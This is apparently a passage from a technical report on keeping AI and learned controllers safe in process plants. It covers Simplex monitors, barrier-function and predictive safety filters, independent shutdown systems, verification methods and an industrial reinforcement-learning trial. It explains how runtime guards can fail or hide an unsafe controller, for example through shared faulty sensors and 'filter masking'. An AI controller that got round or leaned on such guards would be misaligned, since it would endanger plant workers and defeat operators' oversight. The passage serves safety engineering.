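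### Simplex and the recoverable set

The Simplex architecture adds a check on the plant's state. It has three parts: an advanced controller that is not fully verified, a simpler trusted controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the plant. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the permitted states from which the trusted controller can keep the plant inside that set indefinitely. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller before the plant leaves the set.

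The recoverable set can be much smaller than the range of permitted temperatures. In the reactor prone to runaway, where errors grow by 10% a minute, full cooling can reverse any error below 10 °C. Suppose a faulty AI reduces the cooling enough to add 1 °C a minute, and the trusted controller's cooling takes three minutes to take effect.

| Error when the monitor switches | Error when full cooling takes effect | Outcome |
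|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 7.5 °C | Back on target 14 minutes later |
| 4 °C | 8.9 °C | Back on target 22 minutes later |
| 5 °C | 10.2 °C | Runaway |

The system has to switch to the trusted controller by the time the error reaches 4.8 °C, less than half the apparent limit. Switching later fails even when the trusted controller works perfectly. If the monitor checks only once a minute, the error could pass 4.8 °C between checks, so the threshold has to be 3.4 °C.

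For a linear plant under a trusted linear controller, engineers can use a Lyapunov function to calculate a recoverable set as an ellipsoid. Another method works backwards from the limits to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. It is more exact, but on a grid the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) tested an approximate method on a linear model of five linked pendulums with ten state variables. They computed a somewhat smaller safe set in about a second, while a classical exact method had not finished after 24 hours.

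Testing only the present state is often easier. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a modified F-16 fighter. Software simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as level flight, the current state is recoverable. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the set of recoverable states, the software gradually blends the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands.

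A monitor also needs hysteresis, meaning that it returns control to the AI only after the error has fallen well below the 3.4 °C at which the monitor took over. Otherwise a faulty AI could immediately push the error up again.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a plant only against faults in the advanced controller. The trusted controller and the monitor must run correctly. If they run on the same computer as the AI, one hardware fault can disable all three.

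### Control barrier functions

A safety filter changes individual commands instead of replacing the controller. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For a tank 10 metres high, *h* can be 10 minus the level in metres. The filter accepts a command only if the predicted next value satisfies

$$h(k+1) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

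If the command fails this test, the filter applies the nearest one that passes. Suppose the level is 9 metres and γ is 0.2. Then *h* is 1 and must be at least 0.8 after the next step, so the level may rise by at most 0.2 metres. If the AI requests a rise of 0.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.2. It then allows a rise of 0.16 metres in the next step and 0.128 in the one after. After *k* steps *h* is at least 0.8^*k* times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

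Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch explain that with γ = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next step would cross the limit. Smaller values make it act earlier and more gently, which suits slow actuators and noisy measurements. On an electric motor drive, their filter needed at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available for each control step, so a filter of this kind need not add much delay.

Now suppose the level sensor reads 0.5 metres low. The AI again requests a rise of 0.5 metres at every step.

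| Step | True level, correct sensor (m) | Reading, faulty sensor (m) | True level, faulty sensor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 8.50 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9.20 | 8.80 | 9.30 |
| 2 | 9.36 | 9.04 | 9.54 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 9.23 | 9.73 |
| 4 | 9.59 | 9.39 | 9.89 |
| 5 | 9.67 | 9.51 | 10.01 |

With the faulty sensor, the filter calculates *h* as 1.5 instead of 1 and lets the level rise 0.3 metres in the first step. The reading never reaches 10 metres, but the true level rises towards 10.5 metres, so the tank overflows during the fifth step. The filter fails because it uses the same wrong measurement as the controller.

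If engineers know the largest possible sensor error, they can subtract it from *h*. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this maximum is known for a controller that learns while it runs, and its simulated tests include a process with three connected water tanks. With a limit of 10 metres, allowing for an error of 0.5 metres would keep a tank with a faulty sensor below the limit, but a tank with a correct sensor could then fill only to 9.5 metres. A slow drift can exceed any such allowance, so the filter should have its own sensor if possible.

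The proof also requires that a suitable command always exists. Suppose the level is 9.9 metres and an inflow surge raises it by at least 0.05 metres a step even with the outlet fully open. The filter allows a rise of only 0.02 metres, and no valve position can keep the rise that small. Therefore, 10 minus the level is not a valid barrier function for this tank. Finding a valid one is usually the hardest part of the design.

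A filter can also destabilise a loop, because the plant behaves differently when the filter is active. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026) show in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* that switching between the filter's active and inactive modes can make the whole loop unstable even if each mode is stable on its own. It is therefore not enough to test the AI without the filter and add the filter just before start-up.

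### Predictive safety filters

Predictive safety filters look further ahead. Before accepting a command, they search for a backup plan that starts with that command, respects every limit and ends in a state where a simple controller can hold the plant safely.

Suppose the level in the 10-metre tank is at 9 metres and has been rising 0.4 metres per step, and the slow outlet valve can change the rise by only 0.1 metres per step. The AI requests a rise of 0.5 metres. The smallest rises that could follow are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres, which would take the level to 10.5 metres, so a predictive filter rejects the command. It allows a rise of 0.4 metres, because rises of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 metres can follow and the level then stops at 10 metres. The simple barrier with γ = 1 would have accepted the 0.5-metre rise, since 9.5 metres is below the limit, and made the overflow unavoidable.

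The search takes computing time and may fail when the plant is close to a limit. If it fails, the filter can carry out the rest of the last plan it found, which still leads to a safe state if the model is right and no unexpected disturbance occurs. Predictive filters therefore depend on the accuracy of their models, as do the simulation checks on language-model proposals.

*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) tests a filter that always keeps a backup plan. Learned policies violated limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of simulated episodes without the filter, and in none with it under nominal conditions. But the first version of the filter also rejected any proposal that did not lower the predicted value of the objective function enough. It applied only 35.7% of the policy's proposals on a vehicle and 4.4% on a robot arm, so the arm mostly followed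 stored backup plans. A more tolerant version of this test raised the shares to 98.3% and 97.1%.

Zero violations may therefore be weak evidence that the AI itself is safe. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) calls this problem "filter masking" and recommends counting violations before and after filtering, and also testing the policy with its runtime guard switched off. For a process plant, the second test should be run in a simulator. Without these results, operators may not notice that a controller depends on its filter until the filter fails.

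### A safety filter on a full-size car

Some of the most detailed recent hardware results come from cars. A car near the limit of its grip resembles a reactor near runaway, because a late correction may require more than the actuators can deliver. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained a neural network to estimate whether a car could still stay on the track. At each step, their filter compared up to 129 possible commands and, among those that satisfied the barrier condition, chose the one closest to the driver's. If none did, a learned recovery policy took over.

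A professional driver then tried to leave the track. The filter altered his commands 84.1% of the time while the car was moving, and 99% of the time near the edge of the recoverable set. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the track in every session, but the filter did not check the car's full width, so a wheel could have crossed the line.

To measure lost performance, the researchers replaced the driver with an automatic racing controller and compared three versions of the network. Average lap times on an oval ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, a spread of 3.1%. The version that had never trained on this track was not the slowest. Because every lap used a filter, the results show how lap times differed between versions but not how much filtering itself slowed the car.

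The filter needs a value for the friction between tyres and road, and large errors in that value made it fail in simulation. The true value was 0.92. An error of about 0.1 in either direction caused no violations, but 43% of runs left the track when the value was 0.2 too high, and 40% did when it was 0.2 too low. At an error of 0.3, about 90% of runs failed. The tests on the real car covered only values from 0.80 to 1.00, so they did not reach the range where the simulated filter failed.

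Surprisingly, an overly cautious value was almost as dangerous as an optimistic one. The filter then made large, unnecessary corrections that could push the car off the track. A plant could have the same problem. If a reactor's filter is set for a badly fouled cooling jacket, it may cool the reactor too much, which lets unreacted material accumulate. The filter therefore needs testing over the whole range of plant conditions, even when its parameters are pessimistic.

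### How an SIS stays independent

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its value depends on whether they still work after everything else has failed. It is not meant to improve the AI's commands. It may send readings to the control system, but the AI should have no way to bypass the safety system or change its limits. Designers usually arrange the valves so that they move to the safe position if they lose power, air pressure or signal.

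In the 10-metre tank, a separate high-level switch at 9.7 metres could close the inlet valve. The level sensor's 0.5-metre error would not affect the switch. The tank would still overflow if the valve took longer to close than the level took to rise the last 30 centimetres.

Separate equipment can still share a weakness, such as a blocked pipe connection. Suppose two level switches are each out of order 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out of order together about 0.01% of the time. If 5% of failures affect both switches at once, the figure rises about sixfold, to 0.06%. Giving the switches separate pipe connections and different test schedules reduces this risk.

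The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 express the required reliability of a safety function as a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent demands |
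|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The figures apply to the whole chain. If the sensor fails on 0.2% of demands, the logic on 0.01% and the valve on 0.4%, the function fails on about 0.6%, which is in the range for SIL 2. More reliable logic would barely reduce that rate. The standards also set requirements for design, fault tolerance and maintenance, so a low failure rate alone does not qualify a function for a level.

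Many failures stay hidden until someone tests the equipment. If a function develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and engineers test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months, so the function is out of order 0.5% of the time.

### Why frequent trips raise the risk

Each occasion on which the plant needs the SIS is a demand. Let *D* be the number of demands a year, λ the rate of hidden faults and *T* the time between tests. If demands occur at random and the first demand after a fault causes an accident, the average number of accidents a year is

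$$\lambda\left[1-\frac{1-e^{-DT}}{DT}\right].$$

For rare demands, this is close to *D* × λ*T*/2, the demand rate times the average probability of failure. The table uses λ = 0.01 a year and *T* = 1 year.

| Demands | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| One in 10 years | 2,070 years |
| One a year | 270 years |
| Four a year | 130 years |
| One a month | 110 years |

A poor controller that causes four demands a year instead of one every ten years makes accidents about 15 times as frequent, even with the same SIS. At very high demand rates, the accident rate approaches the SIS's fault rate of one in 100 years, because a demand soon follows every fault. The same equipment is in the SIL 2 range when demands are rare, based on its probability of failure, but only in the SIL 1 range when they are frequent, based on its rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour.

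A record of successful trips can hide this risk. With four demands a year, a plant has a 93% chance of going ten years without an accident, with all 40 or so trips working. Even a perfect safety instrumented system would not remove the risk, because every trip leads to a restart, and restarts are dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. If one restart in 10,000 caused a serious accident, a plant that tripped monthly would have one about every 830 years on average, compared with one every 100,000 years for a plant that tripped once a decade.

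How often a plant trips depends largely on its controller. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), basic control alone led to a trip in 15 of 39 test episodes. When the language model Sonnet-5 supervised at high reasoning effort, there were no trips in the 39 episodes. A reference controller also avoided every trip. If each trip had a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 15 trips would be 7%. Some of the test faults were chosen because basic control could not handle them, so the results do not show how often a plant would normally trip.

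An AI controller can also increase the demand rate, for instance by running the plant closer to a limit to raise production. The plant's original safety calculation may then no longer apply. If that calculation assumed one demand in ten years, the chance of any demand in the first three months is 2.5%, so a single trip in that time is a good reason to take the AI out of the loop and investigate.

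## Verification before deployment

Each demand on a shutdown system carries some risk, so engineers want evidence before start-up that a new controller will rarely cause such a demand. They can use a model to prove properties of the closed loop, or run the loop many times and count the failures. Testing each component separately takes less work, but it does not show that the loop is safe.

### Good components in a bad loop

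Suppose a tank controller acts once a minute with a gain of 0.8, so each action removes 0.8 times the measured error. The level reading is one minute old and has random errors of 1 centimetre. An engineer replaces this reading with the average of the last three. On records in which the level swings slowly, by 10 centimetres either way over four hours, the typical error falls from 1.0 to 0.7 centimetres. But the average is a minute older than the single reading, which lowers the stability limit of the gain from 1 to 0.71. At a gain of 0.8, the loop therefore no longer settles, and its swings grow by about 3% a minute.

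Learned components can behave the same way. In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues described earlier, policies performed worse in operation as their error on held-out records fell. When Dixit and colleagues calibrated their obstacle detector on its average error, misdetections in operation exceeded the permitted rate at every level they tried. A component test is more useful if it bounds the component's worst error or steepest response, because a proof about the loop can use that bound.

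### Reachability analysis step by step

Reachability analysis follows a set of starting states instead of a single one. In the steam-heated vessel, the temperature error one minute from now is 0.9 times the current error plus 0.5 times the change in valve opening. Suppose a network has learned to close the valve by 0.8% for each degree of error, and errors above 15 °C are unsafe.

1. Choose the starting states, here all errors from 8 to 12 °C.
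2. Bound the network's output over that set. It closes the valve by between 6.4% and 9.6%.
3. Pass both ranges through the plant model to get a range that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether this range overlaps the unsafe set. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2 with the new range.

If the calculated range of states doesn't overlap the unsafe states, none of the starting states can lead to an unsafe state within the time covered. The calculated range may be too large but never too small, so an overlap doesn't prove that the loop is unsafe.

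Simple interval arithmetic makes the range far too large because it combines the hottest vessel with the weakest correction, giving an upper limit of 0.9 × 12 − 0.5 × 6.4 = 7.6 °C after one minute. The network would apply that correction only at 8 °C, so the true upper limit is 6 °C.

| Minute | True range (°C) | Interval arithmetic (°C) | Starting range split into four (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |
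| 1 | 4 to 6 | 2.4 to 7.6 | 3.6 to 6.4 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | −0.9 to 5.9 | 1.3 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.8 | −5.1 to 6.3 | −0.9 to 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.03 to 0.05 | −16.3 to 16.4 | −4.0 to 4.1 |

The true range halves every minute, while the calculated range widens by 30% a minute and reaches the unsafe set at minute 8. Splitting the starting range into four parts and calculating each separately delays this false alarm to minute 13. With ten state variables, splitting each range into four would create more than a million parts.

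A better method tracks how the command depends on the state. Suppose an analysis of the network shows that its command always lies within 0.5% of the line −0.8*x*. The next error is then within 0.25 °C of half the present one, and the calculated range shrinks to about half a degree either side of the setpoint. The same bound shows that any error of up to 1 °C becomes one of at most 0.75 °C, so a vessel that starts within 1 °C of the setpoint stays within 1 °C indefinitely.

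The way a formula is written can also affect whether a proof succeeds. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives two versions of the same expression. For the same inputs, one yields a range of −5.75 to 1.5 and the other −5 to 0. The proof requires a value no greater than zero, so it succeeds only with the second version.

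### The 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops with neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for three of them, with times in seconds. "Unknown" means that the tool could neither prove the requirement nor find a failure.

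| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Simple car model | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
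| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of states. The docking problem has four states, but no tool has solved it. Its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and both speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the states. A pole balanced on a cart also has four states, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after shrinking each dimension of the starting set to 40% of its original width, which left 2.6% of the volume. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each dimension.

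Training can make a controller easier to verify. The second navigation network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the first. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi and Li (2024) improve the provable bounds directly during training.

A proof also depends on how the model times the controller's updates. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and under that model the same network missed its target range with the same pendulum and starting states. If plant engineers move a verified controller to a faster computer and shorten its update interval, they therefore need a new proof.

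None of the benchmarks models a process plant, and none of their controllers has more than a thousand neurons. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. The simulated reactor and distillation column in Vyas and Mercangöz's tests have 41 states in total, more than three times as many as the largest benchmark has.

### Lyapunov certificates

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed time, such as five seconds for the quadrotor, but a plant runs for months. A Lyapunov certificate removes the time limit. It is a function *V* of the plant's state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If *V* always falls, the plant can't circle around its target or drift away from it.

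For the vessel, *V* can be the square of the temperature error. Suppose the network closes the valve by between 0.5% and 1.5% for each degree of error. The error a minute later is then between 0.15 and 0.65 times the present one, so *V* falls by at least 58% a minute. This proves that every network within those bounds is stable, including any trained later.

In larger systems, engineers rarely find a suitable *V* by hand, so they train a second network to represent it. Training penalises this network at sampled states where *V* is not positive or does not fall. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, including between the samples. Any violations it finds are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The certificate is complete when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

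In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) speed up the check by using a network made of flat pieces. *V* is linear on each piece, so it is positive throughout the piece if it is positive at the corners. They then only need to show that *V* decreases on each piece under the plant's exact equations. They also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

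One method learned and verified a certificate for a ten-state epidemic model, which has no neural controller, in 77 seconds. It took 3,194 seconds for a robot arm with only four states, controlled by a network with four layers of 64 neurons. The choice of verifier also matters. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a four-state power system that one verifier could not finish checking in seven days but another verified.

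According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), exact verification of learned Lyapunov functions reaches systems with six to twelve states. Harapanahalli and colleagues trained and verified a controller for a ten-state quadrotor in less than ten minutes. They used a related certificate that shows any two trajectories approach each other, but its definition does not require the quadrotor to stay inside the verified region. Not all published certificates are proofs. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) presents one for another ten-state system. Every sampled point passed, but the paper calls this numerical evidence, not a formal certificate.

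The proof that *V* falls also doesn't apply once the plant leaves the region the verifier checked, so the guarantee covers only starting states inside a contour of *V* that lies wholly within that region.

### Splitting a large plant into parts

Many process units affect only a few neighbours, which can keep the checks small. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each subsystem its own certificate function *V*. Disturbances aside, the next value of *V* must be at most a weighted sum of the present values for that subsystem and its neighbours. If each subsystem's weights add up to less than 1, the whole system is stable.

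The two vessels on a shared steam line, described earlier, are an example. Let *V*₁ be the size of the first vessel's error and *V*₂ a sixth of the size of the second's. With the second controller slowed, the weights are 0.40 and 0.42 for the first vessel, and 0.12 and 0.86 for the second. Each vessel's weights sum to less than 1 (0.82 and 0.98), so the pair is stable. With two fast controllers, no choice of scale brings both sums below 1, and the swings do grow. Zhou and colleagues tested their method in simulations of vehicle platoons, drone formations and small power grids, not process plants.

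They also allow for errors in the plant model. Suppose engineers compare the vessel's model with the real vessel at temperatures 0.2 °C apart and find differences of at most 0.1 °C. The difference could be larger between those temperatures, but it is at most 0.2 °C if neither the model nor the vessel responds with a slope above 0.5. If *V* is the temperature's distance from the setpoint and must fall by 10% a minute, the verifier must show that it falls by at least 0.2 °C more than that. This is possible only when the temperature is more than 0.5 °C from the setpoint, so the proof shows that the vessel gets close to its setpoint but not that it reaches it exactly. The proof also relies on knowing the real vessel's steepest response in advance.

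A proof about a controller applies only to the model of the system unless it allows for differences between the model and the real system. In a Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor replaces the quadrotor's equations, so a successful proof shows only that the controller stabilises that network's version of the quadrotor.

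### Cameras in the loop

To include a sensor in a proof, engineers need a formula for what it measures in each state. They can write one for some complex sensors. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), for example, certifies a simulated quadrotor that senses its surroundings through six lidar rays. But a camera image has thousands of pixels that depend on light, weather and dirt, and nobody can write down a formula for all of them.

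In 2022, Katz, Corso and colleagues found a way to analyse a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images of the runway. They trained a generator, a network that produces a plausible runway image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and a few numbers that stand for other variation. They then joined the generator to the steering network, so that the combined network turns a position and heading into a steering command and ordinary reachability tools can analyse it. Yarbrough and colleagues use a version of this taxiing network with only two inputs as a benchmark. Their software split its input range into 280,217 regions, each with its own linear formula, in 78 seconds.

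Katz and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, provided every camera image is one that the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover a shadow or a wet surface that the generator can't produce. The researchers therefore measured how much of the real variation the generator reproduces, but this measurement is statistical and depends on the photographs they collected.

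The same limit would apply to a camera that watches a furnace flame. If a generator covered 99% of real images and the camera took one a second, 864 images a day would fall outside the proof. Feedback might correct a single bad command, but soot stays on the camera's window, so the uncovered images would probably come one after another. Dean and colleagues instead bound the error in the quantity that the perception network reports. The proof then needs no model of images, but it relies on the error bound holding in every state the plant visits.

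### Searching for failures

One failure in a faithful simulation is enough to reject a controller, and finding one can be quick. In the ARCH competition's 12-state aeroplane benchmark, JuliaReach started from the highest permitted value of every variable and found a violation within seven control steps. The analysis took two seconds. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one fails, confirms the failure with reachability analysis, because rounding errors can make a simulation misleading.

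Random runs work well only if failures are fairly common. If one starting state in 10,000 leads to an overflow, it takes about 30,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of finding one. A guided search is usually faster. It scores each run by how close the plant came to a limit, for example by the smallest gap between the liquid and the top of the tank, and picks new conditions that are likely to reduce that distance. This helps less when near misses don't resemble failures. For example, if an overflow requires a frozen sensor and an inflow surge at the same moment, neither alone may change the score.

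The last remaining failures can be much harder to find than the first. Yarbrough and colleagues tested three verifiers on a certificate for the robot arm in which only one region still contained a violation. A leading general-purpose verifier took 53 minutes to find it and another found nothing within an hour, while their own region-by-region search found it in 13 seconds.

A search for failures in a plant's control system should vary the starting state, disturbances, delays and sensor errors, and should include stuck valves. Its results do not show how often failures would occur in operation, because the search is designed to pick bad conditions.

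### The 3/*N* rule

Statistical testing estimates that frequency from runs under typical conditions. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *N* runs is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. For any larger *p*, a clean record would be even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

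$$N\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3.0,$$

and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small,

$$p\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The robot in Dixit and colleagues' main simulation had no collisions in 100 new rooms, so its collision rate could still be as high as 3%. Showing that a failure probability is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. For continuous operation, the same calculation uses time instead of runs, so showing a rate below one failure in 100 years takes 300 plant-years without a failure. Most of the evidence for such claims therefore has to come from simulators or from separate protective equipment.

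The rule fails if the runs are not independent. Suppose a test runs each of ten scenarios 100 times, and every run of a scenario ends the same way. The 1,000 runs then contain only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 0.3%.

If engineers test several controllers and select the best, its test results are no longer reliable evidence of its failure rate. A controller that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs without a failure. If engineers test 20 such controllers on separate sets of 100 runs, the chance that at least one passes every run is 62%. They should therefore test the selected controller again on new runs. They should also restart the count of failure-free runs after retraining or retuning it, since the earlier runs tested a different controller.

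The runs must also represent actual operation. If all of them use fresh catalyst and clean heat exchangers, they provide little evidence of how the controller will perform in the plant two years later. A simulator that leaves out sticking valves will never show the failures they cause. If engineers measure success with the same level sensor that the controller uses, they will count an overflow hidden by a biased reading as a success.

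### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can establish | Main assumptions | Scale by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Accuracy on cases like the test data | The loop visits similar cases | Any size |
| Reachability analysis | No unsafe state within a fixed time | Correct plant model, error bounds and update interval | About 12 states and 50 control steps |
| Lyapunov certificate | Return to the target, with no time limit | Correct plant model; the plant stays in the checked region | About 6 to 12 states |
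| Proof with a generated camera image | The same as the proof method it uses | Every real image is one the generator can produce | An aircraft's position and heading |
| Failure search | That a failure exists | Faithful simulator | Any plant that engineers can simulate |
| Failure-free runs | Failure probability below about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence | Independent, representative runs of an unchanged controller | Limited by the number of runs |

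No proof in the table covers a whole process plant with dozens of states and a large network, but restricting the AI's role can make the problem much smaller. Suppose the AI may only choose a tank's level setpoint between 1.8 and 2.2 metres, and a conventional controller without delay moves the level a quarter of the way to the setpoint each minute. If the inflow is steady and the level reading is correct, each new level lies between the old level and the setpoint. A level that starts in that range therefore stays there whatever the AI chooses, and nobody has to analyse the network. Engineers can then use simulation and failure counts mainly to study inflow surges, sensor faults and interactions between units, which this proof leaves out.

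## Bringing AI controllers into service: trials, operating records and rules

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant operates two valves on a purification tower in Yokkaichi, Japan. The tower separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. ENEOS Materials owns the plant, and Yokogawa supplied the controller, which uses the FKDPP algorithm described earlier. The plant already had PID and MPC, but neither could balance the tower's liquid level against its varying supply of waste heat, so operators used to set the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

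### From simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR. In a joint statement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) says that the policy first learned in a simulator, and that engineers then ran it on past operating data to see what it would have done when problems occurred. These data covered a year, according to a *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by a council of three Japanese ministries. Such a test can expose an absurd command, but it can't show how the tower would have responded to it.

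The policy then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system. At one decision every 15 minutes, this comes to about 17,500 decisions. The companies have not published the rejected recommendations, which would be the most informative part of this record because they show where experienced operators disagreed with the policy.

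The AI took control of the valves on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days. It set the valve positions directly instead of sending setpoints to a PID controller. Control Global reports that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to conventional control. The companies had also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

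The trial needed at least 30 days under AI control to count as a success, and it ended when the plant stopped for scheduled maintenance. A Yokogawa vice president gives these details in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The timing was sensible, because a failure would have disrupted little production and engineers could inspect the tower soon afterwards. It also meant the trial covered only winter weather.

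Nobody took over from the AI during the 35 days, but some operators wanted to. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Trial organizers should log every such call as a possible near miss and define in advance when an operator must stop the AI, so that operators don't have to call for permission.

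After the maintenance, the controller went back into service and has now run for more than four years. Sakura says there have been no model-related problems in that time. The plant's staff say the controller keeps the level within 5% of the target, and they would like to reduce that to 2%.

### The evidence behind the savings

The companies' main claim is a 40% cut in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa (2023) limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. The companies do not say how much of the tower's total steam use this was, but if it was a quarter, the total would fall by 10%. The customer calculated and approved the 40% figure, according to a Yokogawa consultant in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

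The RL controller was also compared with operators who had many other tasks, not with a newly designed MPC controller. Plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods, which supports the choice of RL here. MPC might still have worked with a better process model.

There is little independent evidence. The published results all appear to come from the two companies or from people connected with the project, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 conference report. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidized the trial. The ministries' summary describes the system when it was still advisory and contains no results from closed-loop operation. That summary is not fully independent either, because one manager from each company had sat on a committee that drew up the ministry's guidelines on AI reliability in plants.

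The companies' accounts conflict on whether the same AI model stayed in use. In 2023, they said that it could be kept after modifications to the plant. According to a later interview with plant staff, a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022. If the interview is right, different controllers were in use during the 840 hours and the four years.

### What 840 hours and four years can show

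Applied to hours of operation, the 3/*N* rule gives these 95% upper bounds on the failure rate.

| Record without a failure | Hours | Upper bound (failures per hour) | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 840 | 0.0036 | 12 days |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.00034 | 4 months |
| Four years | 35,040 | 0.00009 | 16 months |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 11 years |

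The 35-day trial therefore could not rule out a failure about every 12 days. These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. If the tower is shut down for one month a year, four years provide about 32,000 operating hours, and the bound is still about 0.00009 failures per hour.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the controller does not change, and that someone would have noticed and reported every failure. The first assumption is doubtful for rare conditions. If a controller could fail only in an extreme heatwave and the plant had one such heatwave a year, four years would provide four trials instead of 35,040. Four successes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 53% per heatwave.

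The phrase "no model-related problems" is also unclear, since it could mean no accident, no off-spec product or no intervention by an operator. For safety, the most useful figure is the number of times the AI brought the plant to an alarm or a trip, which the companies have not published.

The four-year record is much stronger evidence for a more modest claim, that the AI is no worse than the operators it replaced. The tower had occasional brief upsets under manual control. If there were two a year and the AI caused them at the same rate, the chance of four years without one would be about 1 in 3,000. The plant could make this comparison from its own records, and other owners would learn more from it than from the failure-rate bound.

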